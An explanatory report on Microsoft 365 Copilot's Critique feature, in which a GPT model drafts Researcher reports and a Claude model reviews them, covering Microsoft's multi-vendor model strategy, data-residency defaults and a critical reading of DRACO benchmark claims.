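# Critique in Copilot Researcher and Microsoft's multi-vendor model strategy

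## How did Copilot come to use models from two companies?

On 30 March 2026 Microsoft released Critique, a feature of the Researcher agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI assistant for businesses. When a user asks Researcher for a report, a GPT model from OpenAI writes the draft, and a Claude model from Anthropic reviews and improves it before the user sees anything. OpenAI and Anthropic are direct competitors. Microsoft had run Copilot on OpenAI's models alone for its first two and a half years.

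### The products and the companies

Microsoft 365, which many people still call Office, is a subscription that includes Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook, Teams and related services. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an add-on to it, and companies buy one licence, or seat, for each employee who will use it. A seat cost $30 per month in March 2026, according to the price list in *Microsoft unveils Copilot Cowork agents built on Anthropic’s AI* (Kahn, 2026). Microsoft introduced Copilot in March 2023, when SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft introduces AI-powered Copilot across Microsoft 365 apps* (2023) described it as OpenAI's newly announced GPT-4 combined with a business's own data.

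That description still explains most of what Copilot is. The language model reads, writes and reasons, using the emails, files, meetings and chats that Microsoft supplies. Microsoft also supplies the permissions that determine which files each employee may see. Because the data and permissions are separate from the model, another company's model can in principle replace GPT.

Researcher is an agent, a program that takes a series of steps towards a goal instead of answering at once. Microsoft (2025) introduced it on 25 March 2025, together with a data-analysis agent called Analyst. If a user asks for a report on the past quarter's work before a client review, Researcher searches the web and the company's own emails, meetings and files, then writes a long report with citations. It can also pull in records from outside systems such as Salesforce. At first, Researcher ran on OpenAI's deep research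 model and Analyst on o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model. Microsoft first offered both agents to customers in Frontier, its early-access program for unfinished Copilot features, and did the same with Critique a year later.

OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models. Microsoft invested in it in 2019 and 2021, and in January 2023 OpenAI (2023) announced a third, multi-billion-dollar investment. Microsoft (2023) said it would put OpenAI's models into its consumer and business products. Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, was to be OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Microsoft introduced Copilot two months later.

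In 2023, it made sense for Copilot to have a single model supplier. According to Fortune (2026), Microsoft had exclusive access to OpenAI's models. It could also use them at no extra cost, so adding a second supplier would have meant paying for something it already had.

Anthropic makes the Claude models and sells them to much the same customers as OpenAI. Anthropic's main cloud partner is Amazon, whose cloud business, AWS, competes with Microsoft's Azure. When Microsoft bought Claude, it was therefore paying a rival of its partner OpenAI and, as long as Claude ran on AWS, its own rival Amazon.

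### Choosing, routing and combining

Microsoft applies the word "multi-model" to several quite different arrangements, and the differences decide what Critique can tell anyone about the company's strategy.

*Model choice* means that the user picks one company's model to do a whole task. For example, a sales manager who wants a report on a competitor opens Researcher and selects Claude from a menu, perhaps because its last report read better.

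With *routing*, software chooses which model handles a request. For example, when an accountant asks Copilot in Excel to total a quarter's travel expenses, a program may determine that a cheap model can do the sum and send the request there, without the accountant needing to know whose model it is. In Copilot, this setting is called auto mode. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that by October 2026, Microsoft had a router that used its own language model to find the cheapest model that could do each job without a loss of quality.

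*Combining models* means having two or more models work on the same task, as Critique does. For example, when a company lawyer asks for an overview of new packaging rules, GPT writes it, Claude checks the claims against the sources and tightens the text, and the lawyer receives one report.

Under choice and routing, GPT and Claude are substitutes, so if one supplier raises its price or falls behind, Microsoft can shift work to the other. When Microsoft combines them, they are complements. Every report uses both, someone has to pay for both, and losing either supplier breaks the arrangement until engineers find a replacement. A company could adopt choice and routing for bargaining power alone, even if the two models were equally good, but the reason to combine them has to be that two models together produce better work than one. Using two suppliers in a feature is therefore weak evidence that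 Microsoft has become less dependent on either.

### Lamanna's proposal

Holmes's *How Microsoft's New Office Chief Fixed Copilot and Won Over Nadella*, published by the technology news site The Information in October 2026, gives the fullest account of how Copilot came to use Anthropic's models. Holmes reported that many Copilot customers were unhappy with it by mid-2025. They complained of bugs and of poor results when they used it for spreadsheets in Excel or slides in PowerPoint. Charles Lamanna, then one of several presidents at Microsoft, took the problem to the chief executive, Satya Nadella.

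Lamanna proposed paying Anthropic for its models. "At the time, that was heresy," he told The Information, in a passage that Parekh quotes. Judson Althoff, who runs Microsoft's commercial business, objected to the price because OpenAI's models came free under the partnership and Claude did not. Lamanna answered with demonstrations in which Claude did better at the mathematics that Excel work requires and produced better-looking PowerPoint slides, and Nadella agreed to the plan. A Chinese retelling of the same article, 爱范儿's *靠押注Claude，他成了微软下一任CEO热门人选* (2026), matches Parekh's account of Althoff and the demonstrations. It adds another objection that Lamanna remembered, that a company with a conviction should see it through.

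That second objection has some force. A team that works with one model can tune every feature to it, whereas a team with two has to test everything twice and keep up with two release schedules. But that tuning was what worried Lamanna. He argued that building Copilot for too long on the assumption of "model monogamy" would "bake in too much dependence on that model's behaviors". Engineers write instructions that suit one model, add workarounds for its typical mistakes, and set up tests that its output happens to pass. None of this looks like a commitment at the time, but it makes switching to a different model steadily harder.

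Lamanna was making two arguments, and only one depends on whose model is better. The demonstrations showed that Claude was better at particular Office tasks in the summer of 2025, which was a reason to buy it only until OpenAI caught up, as Parekh reports it did during 2026. The argument about monogamy would have held even if GPT had won every demonstration, because it concerns the cost of changing suppliers later, when the ranking might be different.

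The 2026 account may favour Lamanna, since it appeared in the month he took charge of Office and its most memorable quotes come from him, after he had won the argument. Reporting from before the first Claude launch supports much of it, however. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Will Use Anthropic Models in Office 365 Copilot* summarised an earlier article in The Information, which described Lamanna leading the work in Office, Microsoft paying AWS for access to Claude, and customers reluctant to pay more for AI in Office after bugs in slide generation and spreadsheet editing. Engadget's *Microsoft reportedly plans to start using Anthropic models* cited the same article's judgement that Claude Sonnet 4 "performs better in subtle but important ways" than GPT-5, with more attractive slides as the example. Engadget also noted that Sonnet 4 was older than GPT-5 and was not Anthropic's best model. Both summaries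 and the 2026 account rely on The Information's reporting, so they are less independent than they look, but the earlier article predates the success that could have coloured Lamanna's memory.

The earlier reporting also suggests motives beyond the demonstrations. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI and Anthropic were both building workplace applications that competed with Office. That gave Microsoft a reason to avoid depending on a single supplier that was becoming a competitor. Microsoft denied any ill feeling, and a spokesperson told The Information that OpenAI would remain its partner on frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. Both the demonstrations and the competition may have influenced Nadella, but the record doesn't show how much each mattered to him.

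Microsoft was already using Claude before adding it to Office. GitHub Copilot, the programming assistant from Microsoft's code-hosting subsidiary GitHub, relied on Anthropic for some advanced features, PYMNTS noted. The departure was adding Claude to Microsoft's main business product, which was already running a free alternative.

### From an optional menu to a standard part of Copilot

Microsoft added Claude to Microsoft 365 Copilot on 24 September 2025, and Lamanna wrote the announcement (Microsoft, 2025). In Researcher, users could switch from OpenAI's reasoning models to Claude Opus 4.1. In Copilot Studio, the tool companies use to build their own agents, they could select Opus 4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4. Lamanna added that OpenAI's latest models would continue to power Copilot.

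Several conditions kept the experiment small. Claude in Researcher was open only to Frontier customers who opted in, and an administrator had to enable it first. Anthropic's models ran outside Microsoft-managed environments and under Anthropic's own terms of service, so a cautious company had to review a second supplier's terms before letting employees use Claude.

Nadella already had larger ambitions. That month he made the remark quoted in the title of ITPro's *Satya Nadella says “our multi-model approach goes beyond choice”*. At that point, Researcher users could do little more than choose a model. Copilot Studio went somewhat further by letting customers who were building an agent assign different subtasks to models from OpenAI, Anthropic or others in Azure's catalogue, but the customers had to design the division of labour themselves.

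Microsoft soon followed with Office Agent, which makes complex presentations and spreadsheets from simple written prompts in the Copilot chatbot. The product targeted the two applications that customers had complained about. Holmes summed up the company's expectations in the headline *Microsoft Hopes Anthropic Will Solve Its Copilot Problems*.

In November the purchase of a model grew into a partnership. On the 18th Anthropic (2025) announced an agreement with Microsoft and Nvidia, the maker of most of the chips on which AI models run. Its terms were these:

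- Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure, and to contract for additional capacity of up to one gigawatt.
- Microsoft committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion.
- Microsoft promised continued access to Claude across its Copilot products, naming GitHub Copilot, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Studio.
- Business customers of Microsoft Foundry, the Azure service for building AI applications, gained direct access to three Claude models.

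Microsoft's deal with Anthropic broadly resembles its 2023 partnership with OpenAI. In both, Microsoft invests money, the laboratory buys computing from Azure, and its models go into Microsoft's products. The main difference is that the Anthropic deal was not exclusive, and Microsoft was one of several customers and suppliers. Amazon remained Anthropic's primary cloud provider and training partner, and the companies advertised Claude as the only frontier model on all three of the largest cloud services.

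Most of the money also goes to Microsoft. Anthropic made a firm commitment to buy Azure services, while Microsoft agreed to invest up to one-sixth of that amount in Anthropic. If business customers came to prefer Claude to GPT, Microsoft would now earn some money from the shift through Azure. However, *M365 Copilot Adds Choice (and Risk) with Anthropic’s Claude* (Berry, 2026), an analyst report updated in June 2026, found that Copilot's requests to Claude still left Azure for Anthropic's servers in Amazon or Google data centres, most of them in the United States, while OpenAI's models ran inside Azure.

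The next step was legal, and it probably did more than any other to make Critique possible. On 7 January 2026 Anthropic became a subprocessor, a company that handles customer data on Microsoft's behalf and under Microsoft's contracts. Customers no longer had to accept Anthropic's separate terms. According to Microsoft's guidance for administrators, Microsoft's product terms, data protection agreement and copyright commitment now covered Claude too. Microsoft also changed Claude's default setting from off to on for most commercial customers.

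Without that change, every customer would have needed an agreement with Anthropic before Researcher could send each draft to Claude, so Microsoft could not have made that step the default.

Microsoft left Claude off by default in the European Union, the neighbouring EFTA countries and the United Kingdom because the Anthropic models fell outside its commitment to process European customers' data within Europe. Claude was not available to government customers at all. The rollout was late even where Claude was on by default. Microsoft had expected Claude to be broadly available in Researcher under the new terms by the end of January, but a notice of 2 February, reproduced in *Coming Soon* by the German IT firm itelio, attributed the delay to additional validation. Berry doubted that subprocessor status would satisfy every company with strict rules on where its data may go, and advised customers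 with open questions to disable Anthropic until they had answers.

On 9 March 2026, three weeks before Critique, Microsoft combined several of these developments in a release it called Wave 3 of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The most ambitious part was Copilot Cowork, an agent for long, multi-step jobs. For example, it can prepare for a customer meeting by assembling the presentation, pulling together the financial figures, emailing the team and scheduling preparation time. Jared Spataro, who heads marketing for Microsoft's workplace AI, told Kahn that Cowork used Claude for its reasoning. It also used Anthropic's "agentic harness", the software that lets a model operate other programs and limits what it may do. Microsoft's version runs in the cloud, inside the customer's Microsoft 365 environment and under its security rules, whereas Anthropic's own Claude Cowork runs on the user's computer.

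Microsoft also added Claude to Copilot's main chat window that day, again through Frontier. A wider rollout was planned by early April, according to a second notice, itelio's *Anthropic Claude is now available in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft announced E7 as well, a bundle on sale from 1 May at $99 per user per month. It contains the company's top Office subscription, Copilot, identity and network security tools, and Agent 365, a system for supervising AI agents. Kahn calculated that the parts would cost $117 if bought separately. Microsoft doesn't charge extra for Claude in either the bundle or the ordinary Copilot licence, so it bears the cost of the second supplier itself.

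The argument Lamanna had made in private was now Microsoft's official position. Althoff, who had resisted paying for Claude, presented the new suite in Microsoft's *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust*, where he called Copilot "model diverse by design" and contrasted it with "betting on a single model". But Microsoft had first built all of Copilot around OpenAI, as Kahn reminded readers. Spataro gave a more practical reason for the change: "Every 60 days at least, there's a new king of the hill." He said customers did not want to switch vendors each time that happened.

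Microsoft's *Powering Frontier Transformation with Copilot and agents* (2026) overstated how far Copilot had automated the choice of model. It says that Copilot "automatically applies the right model for the task", but Kahn, reporting on the same release, described customers picking the model they wanted. Three months later, Berry found that GPT was still Copilot's general default and Claude was an option in the chat menu. Berry expected the menu to matter less over time because, as the models grow more alike, users gain less from choosing between them and the platform can choose for them.

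Cowork fits the slogan least well. In *Copilot Cowork*, Microsoft promised users that their work was "not limited by one brand of models", yet Cowork ran on Claude and, as of Berry's June update, had no model menu. If an administrator switches Anthropic off, Cowork stops working. Copilot had gone from depending on OpenAI throughout to depending on OpenAI for some features and on Anthropic for at least one. That spreads the risk across the product as a whole but doesn't help a customer who relies on Cowork.

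### What Critique added

By 29 March 2026, the day before the launch, Claude had a place in each of these parts of Microsoft 365 Copilot:

| Part of Copilot | Claude available from | How a task reached a model |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | September 2025 | The user picked GPT or Claude |
| Copilot Studio | September 2025 | The builder of the agent picked, and could assign subtasks to different models |
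| Agent Mode in Excel | By January 2026 | The user could select Claude |
| Copilot Chat | March 2026, in Frontier | GPT by default, with Claude as an option |
| Copilot Cowork | March 2026, in testing | Microsoft had built it on Claude |

Microsoft 365 Copilot was therefore a multi-vendor product before Critique existed. By 30 March 2026, Researcher had offered Claude for about six months, and the second supplier was backed by an investment, a promise of continued access and a data-protection contract.

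Before Critique, a Researcher user who selected Claude got a report from Claude instead of one from GPT. With Critique, both models worked on the same report, and the user no longer had to choose between them. A skilled customer could perhaps have built something similar in Copilot Studio, where mixing models had been possible since September, but now Microsoft had designed the combination itself and put it where users would find it without searching. According to the launch post, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), written by a Microsoft employee under a user name, Critique would run whenever the model menu was set to "Auto". The label is a little confusing because elsewhere in Copilot auto mode means that software picks one model, while in Researcher it now meant that the user got two.

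The same post also introduced Council, in which an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each write a complete report and a third model summarises where they agree and differ. Council suits readers who want to see the disagreement. Microsoft chose Critique as the default, so users get a single text that doesn't show where the models disagreed.

The default reached only some Copilot customers at first, because Microsoft limited both features to Frontier. In Europe, an administrator would presumably have had to enable Anthropic before Critique could run.

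The launch did not take any work away from OpenAI. In the default mode, GPT still wrote every draft, and Claude then reviewed it. Constellation Research's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher agent goes multi-model* (2026) described the news that day as a sign that Microsoft was diversifying away from OpenAI, which was true in the sense that a second company's model now contributed to each report. The launch post did not disclose which company's model held which role, and gauravanand stressed that the design leaves Microsoft free to change the assignments. In its public product roadmap, Microsoft (2026) listed GPT as the drafter and Claude as the reviewer, responsible for accuracy, completeness and the integrity of the citations.

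## How does Critique divide the work between GPT and Claude?

GPT does the research and writes the first version of the report, and Claude writes the version that the user reads. According to gauravanand's launch post and Microsoft's support pages, a report goes through these steps:

1. The user types a request in Researcher.
2. GPT plans the task.
3. GPT searches the web and the company's own material, and goes back for more as it learns what it needs.
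4. GPT writes a draft with citations.
5. Claude examines the draft against a rubric, a fixed list of things to assess.
6. Claude writes an improved report, which Researcher delivers to the user.

The rubric covers source reliability, completeness and what Microsoft calls evidence grounding. Claude should prefer reputable, verifiable sources that suit the subject. It also checks whether the report answers the whole request and offers relevant insights. Grounding is the strictest part, because every key claim must have a reliable source and a precise citation.

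The rubric's three parts don't cover reasoning, so a report could satisfy all of them and still draw the wrong conclusion from well-sourced facts. Claude may well notice a bad inference while it works, and gauravanand did describe the reviewer as validating claims and improving structure.

gauravanand also called the design a "feedback loop", which is generous. The published sequence runs in one direction. It has no step in which Claude sends the draft back with comments, or in which GPT can object to a change.

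### Is the reviewer a second author?

Microsoft said it aimed to strengthen the report "without turning the reviewer into a second author", but in the next sentence of the post it wrote that the reviewer "generates an enhanced report". The two statements are compatible if the author chooses the evidence and the line of argument, and the reviewer reworks the text within those limits.

Some of Microsoft's test findings fit that reading. Citations improved mainly because Critique used existing sources better, and much less because it added new ones. But other findings suggest that Critique also adds missing analysis, which is an author's work. The largest measured gain was in breadth and depth of analysis, and gauravanand credited Critique with finding missing angles and closing gaps in coverage.

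The launch post doesn't specify where the added material comes from. GPT may have retrieved it and left it out of the draft, Claude may have searched for it, or Claude may have drawn it from its training data, which would be hard to reconcile with the rule that key claims need sources. The post also doesn't explain whether Claude can open the cited documents or has to judge them from the draft. A review based only on the draft would be much weaker.

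Users can't see which parts of a report are GPT's work and which are Claude's. Microsoft's instructions for Critique cover only choosing it and entering a request, and don't describe a way to see GPT's draft or Claude's changes. Copilot displays an indicator when a Claude model is in use, according to Microsoft's guidance for administrators, but this doesn't show whether Claude corrected two citations or rewrote every paragraph. Running the same request through GPT alone wouldn't recover the draft, because GPT might search differently and produce a different text.

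Claude therefore does more than the word "reviewer" suggests, but Researcher can run without it. Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* lists four options: Critique, Council, GPT alone and Claude alone. If either supplier withdrew, Microsoft would lose Critique but would still have a working research agent.

### An invented request

In a hypothetical example, a purchasing manager at a furniture maker asks Researcher whether the company should move its plywood orders to a cheaper supplier next year. GPT finds both suppliers' quotes in the manager's email, the current contract in a shared folder and several web pages about freight costs. Its draft recommends the cheaper supplier and predicts a saving of up to 12%.

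Claude then reviews the draft. GPT has cited a shipping company's advertising page for the claim that freight costs will keep falling. Claude replaces that source with official trade statistics that GPT had also retrieved, and softens the forecast to match them. Claude also removes a promise of delivery within six weeks because the draft has no source for it. GPT has overlooked a contract clause requiring six months' notice. Claude adds it, since the manager asked about next year and the report would be incomplete without it. The finished report still favours the new supplier, but only after the notice period ends.

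Claude would probably miss other errors. If the quality department keeps its complaints about the cheaper supplier in a folder that GPT never searched, nothing in the draft would lead Claude to them. If the price quotation in the manager's inbox is out of date, the report could cite it accurately and still give the wrong price. The predicted saving might also be wrong because it compares two different grades of plywood, even though every figure has a source.

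Claude could also introduce an error. If it shortened "up to 12%" to "12%", the manager would get a stronger claim than the evidence supports, and Microsoft describes no later step that would catch the change.

Microsoft's claims for Critique seem to hold only partly in a case like this. Nicole Herskowitz, a corporate vice president responsible for Microsoft 365 and Copilot, told Reuters that using several models would keep hallucinations (false information from a model) in check and speed up users' work (TechCentral, 31 March 2026). The first claim is plausible for statements with no source, such as the six-week delivery, but less so for statements with a bad source. A second pass adds processing time, so any time saved has to come from the user's own work. Microsoft's notice to administrators, *Auto Critique and Model Council features in Researcher (Frontier program)* (2026), gives less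 rework as one of the purposes. But a manager who saves time by checking less is more likely to miss the outdated quotation and the mismatched plywood.

### How Council differs

In Council, a GPT agent and a Claude agent research the same request separately and at the same time. A third model, which gauravanand called the judge, then reads both reports and writes a short "cover letter". The letter summarizes the main findings, where the reports agree, where they differ in the size of an effect, framing or interpretation, and what only one of them contributed. gauravanand didn't say which company makes the judge.

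The name "judge" is a little misleading because the judge doesn't pick a winner or merge the reports. Both remain available in full, and according to Microsoft's support page, the user decides whether to choose one or combine them.

In the plywood case, Council would be more likely than Critique to find the complaints, because Claude's agent does its own research and might search the folder that GPT's agent missed. The cover letter would then note that only one report mentioned the complaints. In Critique, Claude starts from GPT's draft and can easily overlook whatever GPT failed to find. However, Council requires two full investigations instead of one, plus the judge's work, and it gives a manager who wanted one answer two reports to read.

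Agreement between the reports is also weaker evidence than it looks, because both agents may find the same outdated price quote. The cover letter will then record that they agree on the price.

The models do not respond to each other in either mode. One commenter under the launch post, who was also promoting a multi-model product, wanted such an exchange, in which several models would make proposals, criticise each other's, revise their own and then vote.

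### The plan to let GPT review Claude

Microsoft told Reuters at the launch that it expected to make Critique "bi-directional", so that GPT could review Claude's drafts as well. The company gave no date.

While the roles are fixed, Critique needs both GPT and Claude, so it gives Microsoft little bargaining power with its suppliers. If each model could fill either role, Microsoft could assign the work by quality or price, and each supplier would know that the other could take over its half.

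Microsoft does not appear to have released the reverse arrangement, in which Claude drafts and GPT reviews. The roadmap entry for Critique, last updated on 4 August 2026, still describes GPT as drafting and Claude as reviewing, and Microsoft's support pages give the models the same roles. A user who prefers Claude as the writer can select Claude alone, but then gets no review from GPT. In March, gauravanand stressed that the design allows the roles to be reassigned, but customers cannot reassign them.

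### Who can use Critique

To use Critique, a person needs a paid Copilot licence. Their employer must be in the Frontier program, and the employer's administrator must allow Anthropic's models. Critique works only in the desktop and web versions of the Copilot app.

Hale (2026), in *Microsoft will now sell business Copilot without you needing a Microsoft 365 subscription*, reported on 3 December that businesses can now buy Copilot as a standalone product. More businesses can therefore get the licence, but the Frontier requirement still applies.

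According to Microsoft's notice to administrators, Critique and Council both become available once Claude is on in Researcher. A company that wants to offer Claude as an alternative to GPT has no separate setting to block Critique, the mode in which Claude rewrites GPT's drafts.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether Critique runs by default. The launch post and the guide to model choice say it does, with the menu set to "Auto". But the notice to administrators, as revised on 29 April, says Critique runs when the user selects it, and the feature's support page tells users to pick it from the menu. Berry, writing independently in June, listed it as the default. That is more likely to be correct for Frontier customers, and the conflicting instructions may reflect a change in the menu's labels, but Microsoft has not reconciled the two versions.

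The default setup also doesn't give customers Anthropic's strongest models. In June, Berry found that Researcher used models from the Opus series, both alone and in Critique. More advanced models, such as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, are off by default in every region. Constantin (2026) explained in *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* that administrators have to opt in to these models separately because Anthropic keeps data from them, mostly for up to 30 days. Microsoft's usual contract terms don't cover this stored data.

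### Where Claude is on, and where the data goes

The location of Claude's servers matters more with Critique than it would if Claude were an optional model. GPT builds its draft from emails, contracts and other internal files, and Claude must receive that draft to review it. If Critique is the default, confidential material may go to Anthropic's model even though the user never chose Claude.

As of 5 December 2026, Claude is off by default in the EU, the EFTA countries and the United Kingdom. Microsoft plans to turn it on there on 9 December for every organisation whose administrator hasn't made a choice.

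| Customers | Claude's default on 5 December 2026 | From 9 December | Where Claude processes the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most businesses outside Europe | On | No change | Anthropic's servers in Amazon or Google data centres, mainly in the US, as of June |
| EU and EFTA | Off | On, unless an administrator has declined | Moving to the EU and EFTA area during December |
| United Kingdom | Off | On, unless an administrator has declined | In the US |
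| US government clouds | Unavailable | No change announced | Not applicable |

The EU and EFTA switch follows a change in data handling. On 5 November, Lamanna (2026) announced in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* that Claude's work for Copilot would move inside that boundary by the end of the year. The boundary is Microsoft's contractual commitment to store and process customers' data within the EU and EFTA. Lamanna didn't name the operator of the data centres, so the announcement doesn't establish that Copilot's requests to Claude will stay on Azure.

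Lamanna's post still described Claude as off by default in the region. Nine days later, Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) gave the new default and its date. According to that timetable, processing starts to move in December, while Lamanna promised only that it would move by the end of the year. It is therefore unclear whether the move will be complete on the day Claude comes on, so a cautious administrator has reason to ask.

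British customers get the new default but not the new protection, because the UK lies outside the EU Data Boundary. ChangePilot's *Microsoft 365 December 2026 Updates*, a round-up for administrators dated 2 December, found no commitment from Microsoft to process the data in Britain. Constantin, citing The Register, reported that Anthropic processes it in the United States.

The switch will also override a setting that some European administrators had chosen. Since the spring, Microsoft had let them allow Claude in Word, Excel and PowerPoint only, which left Critique unavailable. Microsoft is retiring that setting on 9 December and, as ChangePilot notes, giving all users in the organisations that used it full access to Claude. Administrators who want to keep Claude out of Researcher will have to restrict it by user or group, or turn it off altogether.

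Anthropic now also offers Claude on Azure through Microsoft Foundry. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*, developers can choose where processing happens, and Anthropic is the data processor. For Copilot customers, Anthropic instead works under Microsoft's contracts, so the Foundry release doesn't show that Copilot's data now stays in Azure.

US government customers have Researcher but not Critique. Microsoft (2026) has launched Researcher in GCC, one of its government clouds. Anthropic's models were missing there early in the year because they lacked FedRAMP certification, the US government's security approval for cloud services. Berry still found no Anthropic models there in June. The August roadmap entry for Critique covers only Microsoft's standard worldwide cloud, so general release would not bring it to government customers.

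### A release that has slipped to December

Microsoft's roadmap record from April shows that it originally planned to move Critique from Frontier to general availability in July 2026. Critique wasn't released that month, and on 4 August Microsoft changed the date to December and left the status at "in development". The entry gives no reason. The five-month delay could be due to the European data arrangements, the cost of running two models or the quality of the reports, but there is no evidence to choose between them.

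Microsoft had not announced general availability by 5 December. ChangePilot's table of the month's main changes doesn't include Critique, although a vendor's selection is only weak evidence of what Microsoft will release. More than three weeks remain before the revised date passes.

Critique has been an experiment for its first eight months. Microsoft warns Frontier users that such features may change, and it would lose little by withdrawing one. The launch is good evidence that the Researcher team thinks two models are worth combining for long reports, but much weaker evidence that Microsoft as a whole has decided to build its products that way.

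The work on Claude's defaults and data handling is much broader, covering Chat, the Office apps and Cowork as well as Researcher. It also applies to customers who don't know about Critique. But Microsoft would need to do the same work even if it only wanted to offer Claude as an alternative to GPT. The work commits Microsoft to having Anthropic as a supplier, but it doesn't determine how often GPT and Claude will work on the same task.

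General release would commit Microsoft more seriously to combining GPT and Claude. If it meets the December date and keeps Critique as the default, Microsoft will have to pay for a second model's work on routine Researcher reports for most of its commercial customers, including those in Europe who don't change the new setting.

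## Do the test results show that two vendors are better than one?

Microsoft's tests suggest that Researcher writes better reports with Critique than without it, by about three points out of 100 on most measures. They don't show that the improvement comes from using two companies' models, because Critique also added a second round of work, and Microsoft published no test that separates the two changes. The best-known figure, a lead of 13.88%, comes from a separate comparison with a product made by Perplexity, an AI search company.

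### What DRACO measures

Zhong and colleagues (2026) designed the test, DRACO, for deep research systems such as Researcher. It has 100 tasks in 10 domains, including law, medicine, finance and product comparison. One task is to identify who designed the treehouses for a 2008 exhibition at Longwood Gardens, with a source from that time describing the design. Another is to determine which directors count as independent under Nasdaq's rules.

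gauravanand's launch post credited the test to researchers from Perplexity and academia. According to the HBS AI Institute, the academic was Jeremy Yang of Harvard Business School, and the other authors were at Perplexity. They started from 1,000 difficult requests that Perplexity's users made in September and October 2025. Language models then removed personal details, made the requests more specific and filtered out unsuitable ones, and human experts checked the final 100.

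Each task has its own rubric. Twenty-six specialists, among them doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, wrote the rubrics with help from a language model. An average rubric has about 39 criteria in four dimensions:

- Factual accuracy, with about 20 criteria
- Breadth and depth of analysis, with about nine
- Presentation, with about six
- Citation quality, with about five

A language model acts as judge and marks each criterion as met or unmet. Every criterion has a weight, which is negative if it describes a fault. The score is:

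*score = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total of the positive weights*

The result can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. Suppose a small rubric gives 10 points for the right market size, 10 for the right growth rate and 5 for citing official statistics, and deducts 10 for an unsupported claim. A report that gets both figures right but cites no official statistics and makes an unsupported claim scores 10 out of 25, or 40%.

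The score depends heavily on which model does the grading. Zhong and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Pro as their main judge and repeated the grading with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Perplexity's best system scored 70.5 with Gemini, 75.5 with Sonnet and 50.4 with GPT-5.2.

DRACO also leaves out much of what Researcher is for. Its tasks are in English, each system gets one request with no follow-up, and the answers come from public sources. A good score therefore doesn't show how well Critique handles a company's own emails and contracts.

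### Where the 13.88% comes from

Microsoft ran Critique on all 100 tasks with GPT-5.2 as the judge and averaged five runs per question. gauravanand reported that Critique scored 7.0 points higher than the best system in the DRACO paper, Perplexity Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6. That system scored 50.4 with the same judge, so Critique scored about 57.4, or 13.9% higher. Microsoft's figure of 13.88% presumably comes from unrounded scores.

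| System | DRACO score, GPT-5.2 as judge |
|---|---|
| Researcher with Critique | 57.4 |
| Perplexity Deep Research with Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.4 |
| Perplexity Deep Research with Claude Opus 4.5 | 43.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search and code tools | 42.7 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 37.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search and code tools | 31.9 |
| OpenAI Deep Research with o3 | 31.7 |
| OpenAI Deep Research with o4-mini | 25.3 |

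Some press accounts attributed this lead over a competitor to the use of two models. GeekWire wrote that the "multi-model approach has led to a 13.8% improvement". TechRadar's *When intelligence and trust move together, AI stops being an experiment* said that Critique reached 57.4% "thanks to the multi-model setup" and called it more than twice as reliable as OpenAI's o4-mini system. But the rubric also rewards coverage and presentation, so a score twice as high doesn't mean half as many errors. TechRadar did note that Microsoft hadn't compared Critique with a newer model such as GPT-5.4 working alone. Engadget's *Microsoft's research assistant can now use multiple AI models simultaneously* was more careful, reporting only that Critique scored "somewhat higher" than Perplexity's recent systems.

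The percentage is also easy to misread because DRACO scores are themselves percentages. A lead of 13.88 points would have put Critique above 64.

gauravanand gave a standard error of 1.90 for the lead. Taken at face value, that puts the true lead somewhere between 3.3 and 10.7 points, with 95% confidence. The post doesn't explain the calculation, however. If 1.90 describes only the uncertainty in Critique's own score and Perplexity's score is equally uncertain, the range could be as wide as 1.7 to 12.3. Critique was probably ahead in either case, but the two decimal places in "13.88%" suggest far more precision than the test had.

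Differences of about seven points are also common in this table. Perplexity gained 7.1 points by moving from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Its system also scored 7.7 points more than Opus 4.6 did with ordinary search and code tools, so good software around a single model added about as much. Critique's lead over Perplexity's product could come from having a reviewer from another company, or from its different models, search or software.

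Microsoft took its rivals' scores from the paper instead of running their systems again. gauravanand described the result as an "apples-to-apples comparison" because Microsoft used the published grading method, but several conditions were different:

- **Age.** The OpenAI systems in the paper ran on models from June 2025, nine months before Critique's launch.
- **Product.** Zhong and colleagues could not test Anthropic's own research mode, which Anthropic didn't offer to developers, so they gave Claude search and code tools instead. GeekWire was therefore wrong to say that Critique had beaten a standalone deep research tool from Anthropic.
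- **Choice of tasks.** The researchers picked requests where Perplexity's users had seemed unhappy, and sent a rubric back for revision if Perplexity's system scored above 90% on it. Both steps made the test harder for Perplexity in particular.
- **Access to the answers.** DRACO's rubrics have been public since February 2026, so a system that searches the web can come across them.

OpenRouter, which sells access to many developers' models through one service, ran into the last problem. Thomas reported in *Surpassing Frontier Performance with Fusion* that models found the grading rubric through ordinary searches, and that OpenRouter then blocked the sites that hosted it. Zhong and colleagues presumably tested Perplexity before they released the rubrics. Microsoft's post doesn't mention blocking any sites. There is no evidence that Researcher found the rubrics, but a reader can't rule it out.

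### How much did Critique improve Researcher?

Microsoft also compared Critique with Researcher running on a single model. This is a much better test of the new feature, because most of the surrounding product stayed the same. Critique scored 3.33 points higher for breadth and depth of analysis, 3.04 higher for presentation and 2.58 higher for factual accuracy. gauravanand wrote that citation quality also improved, but gave no figure in the text.

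The text also didn't include an overall gain, but the other figures put a rough limit on it. A total DRACO score is approximately a weighted average of the four dimensions, so the total probably rose by no more than the largest gain, 3.33 points. Researcher would then have scored at least about 54 without Critique. It was already well ahead of Perplexity, and more than half of the seven-point lead did not come from Claude's review.

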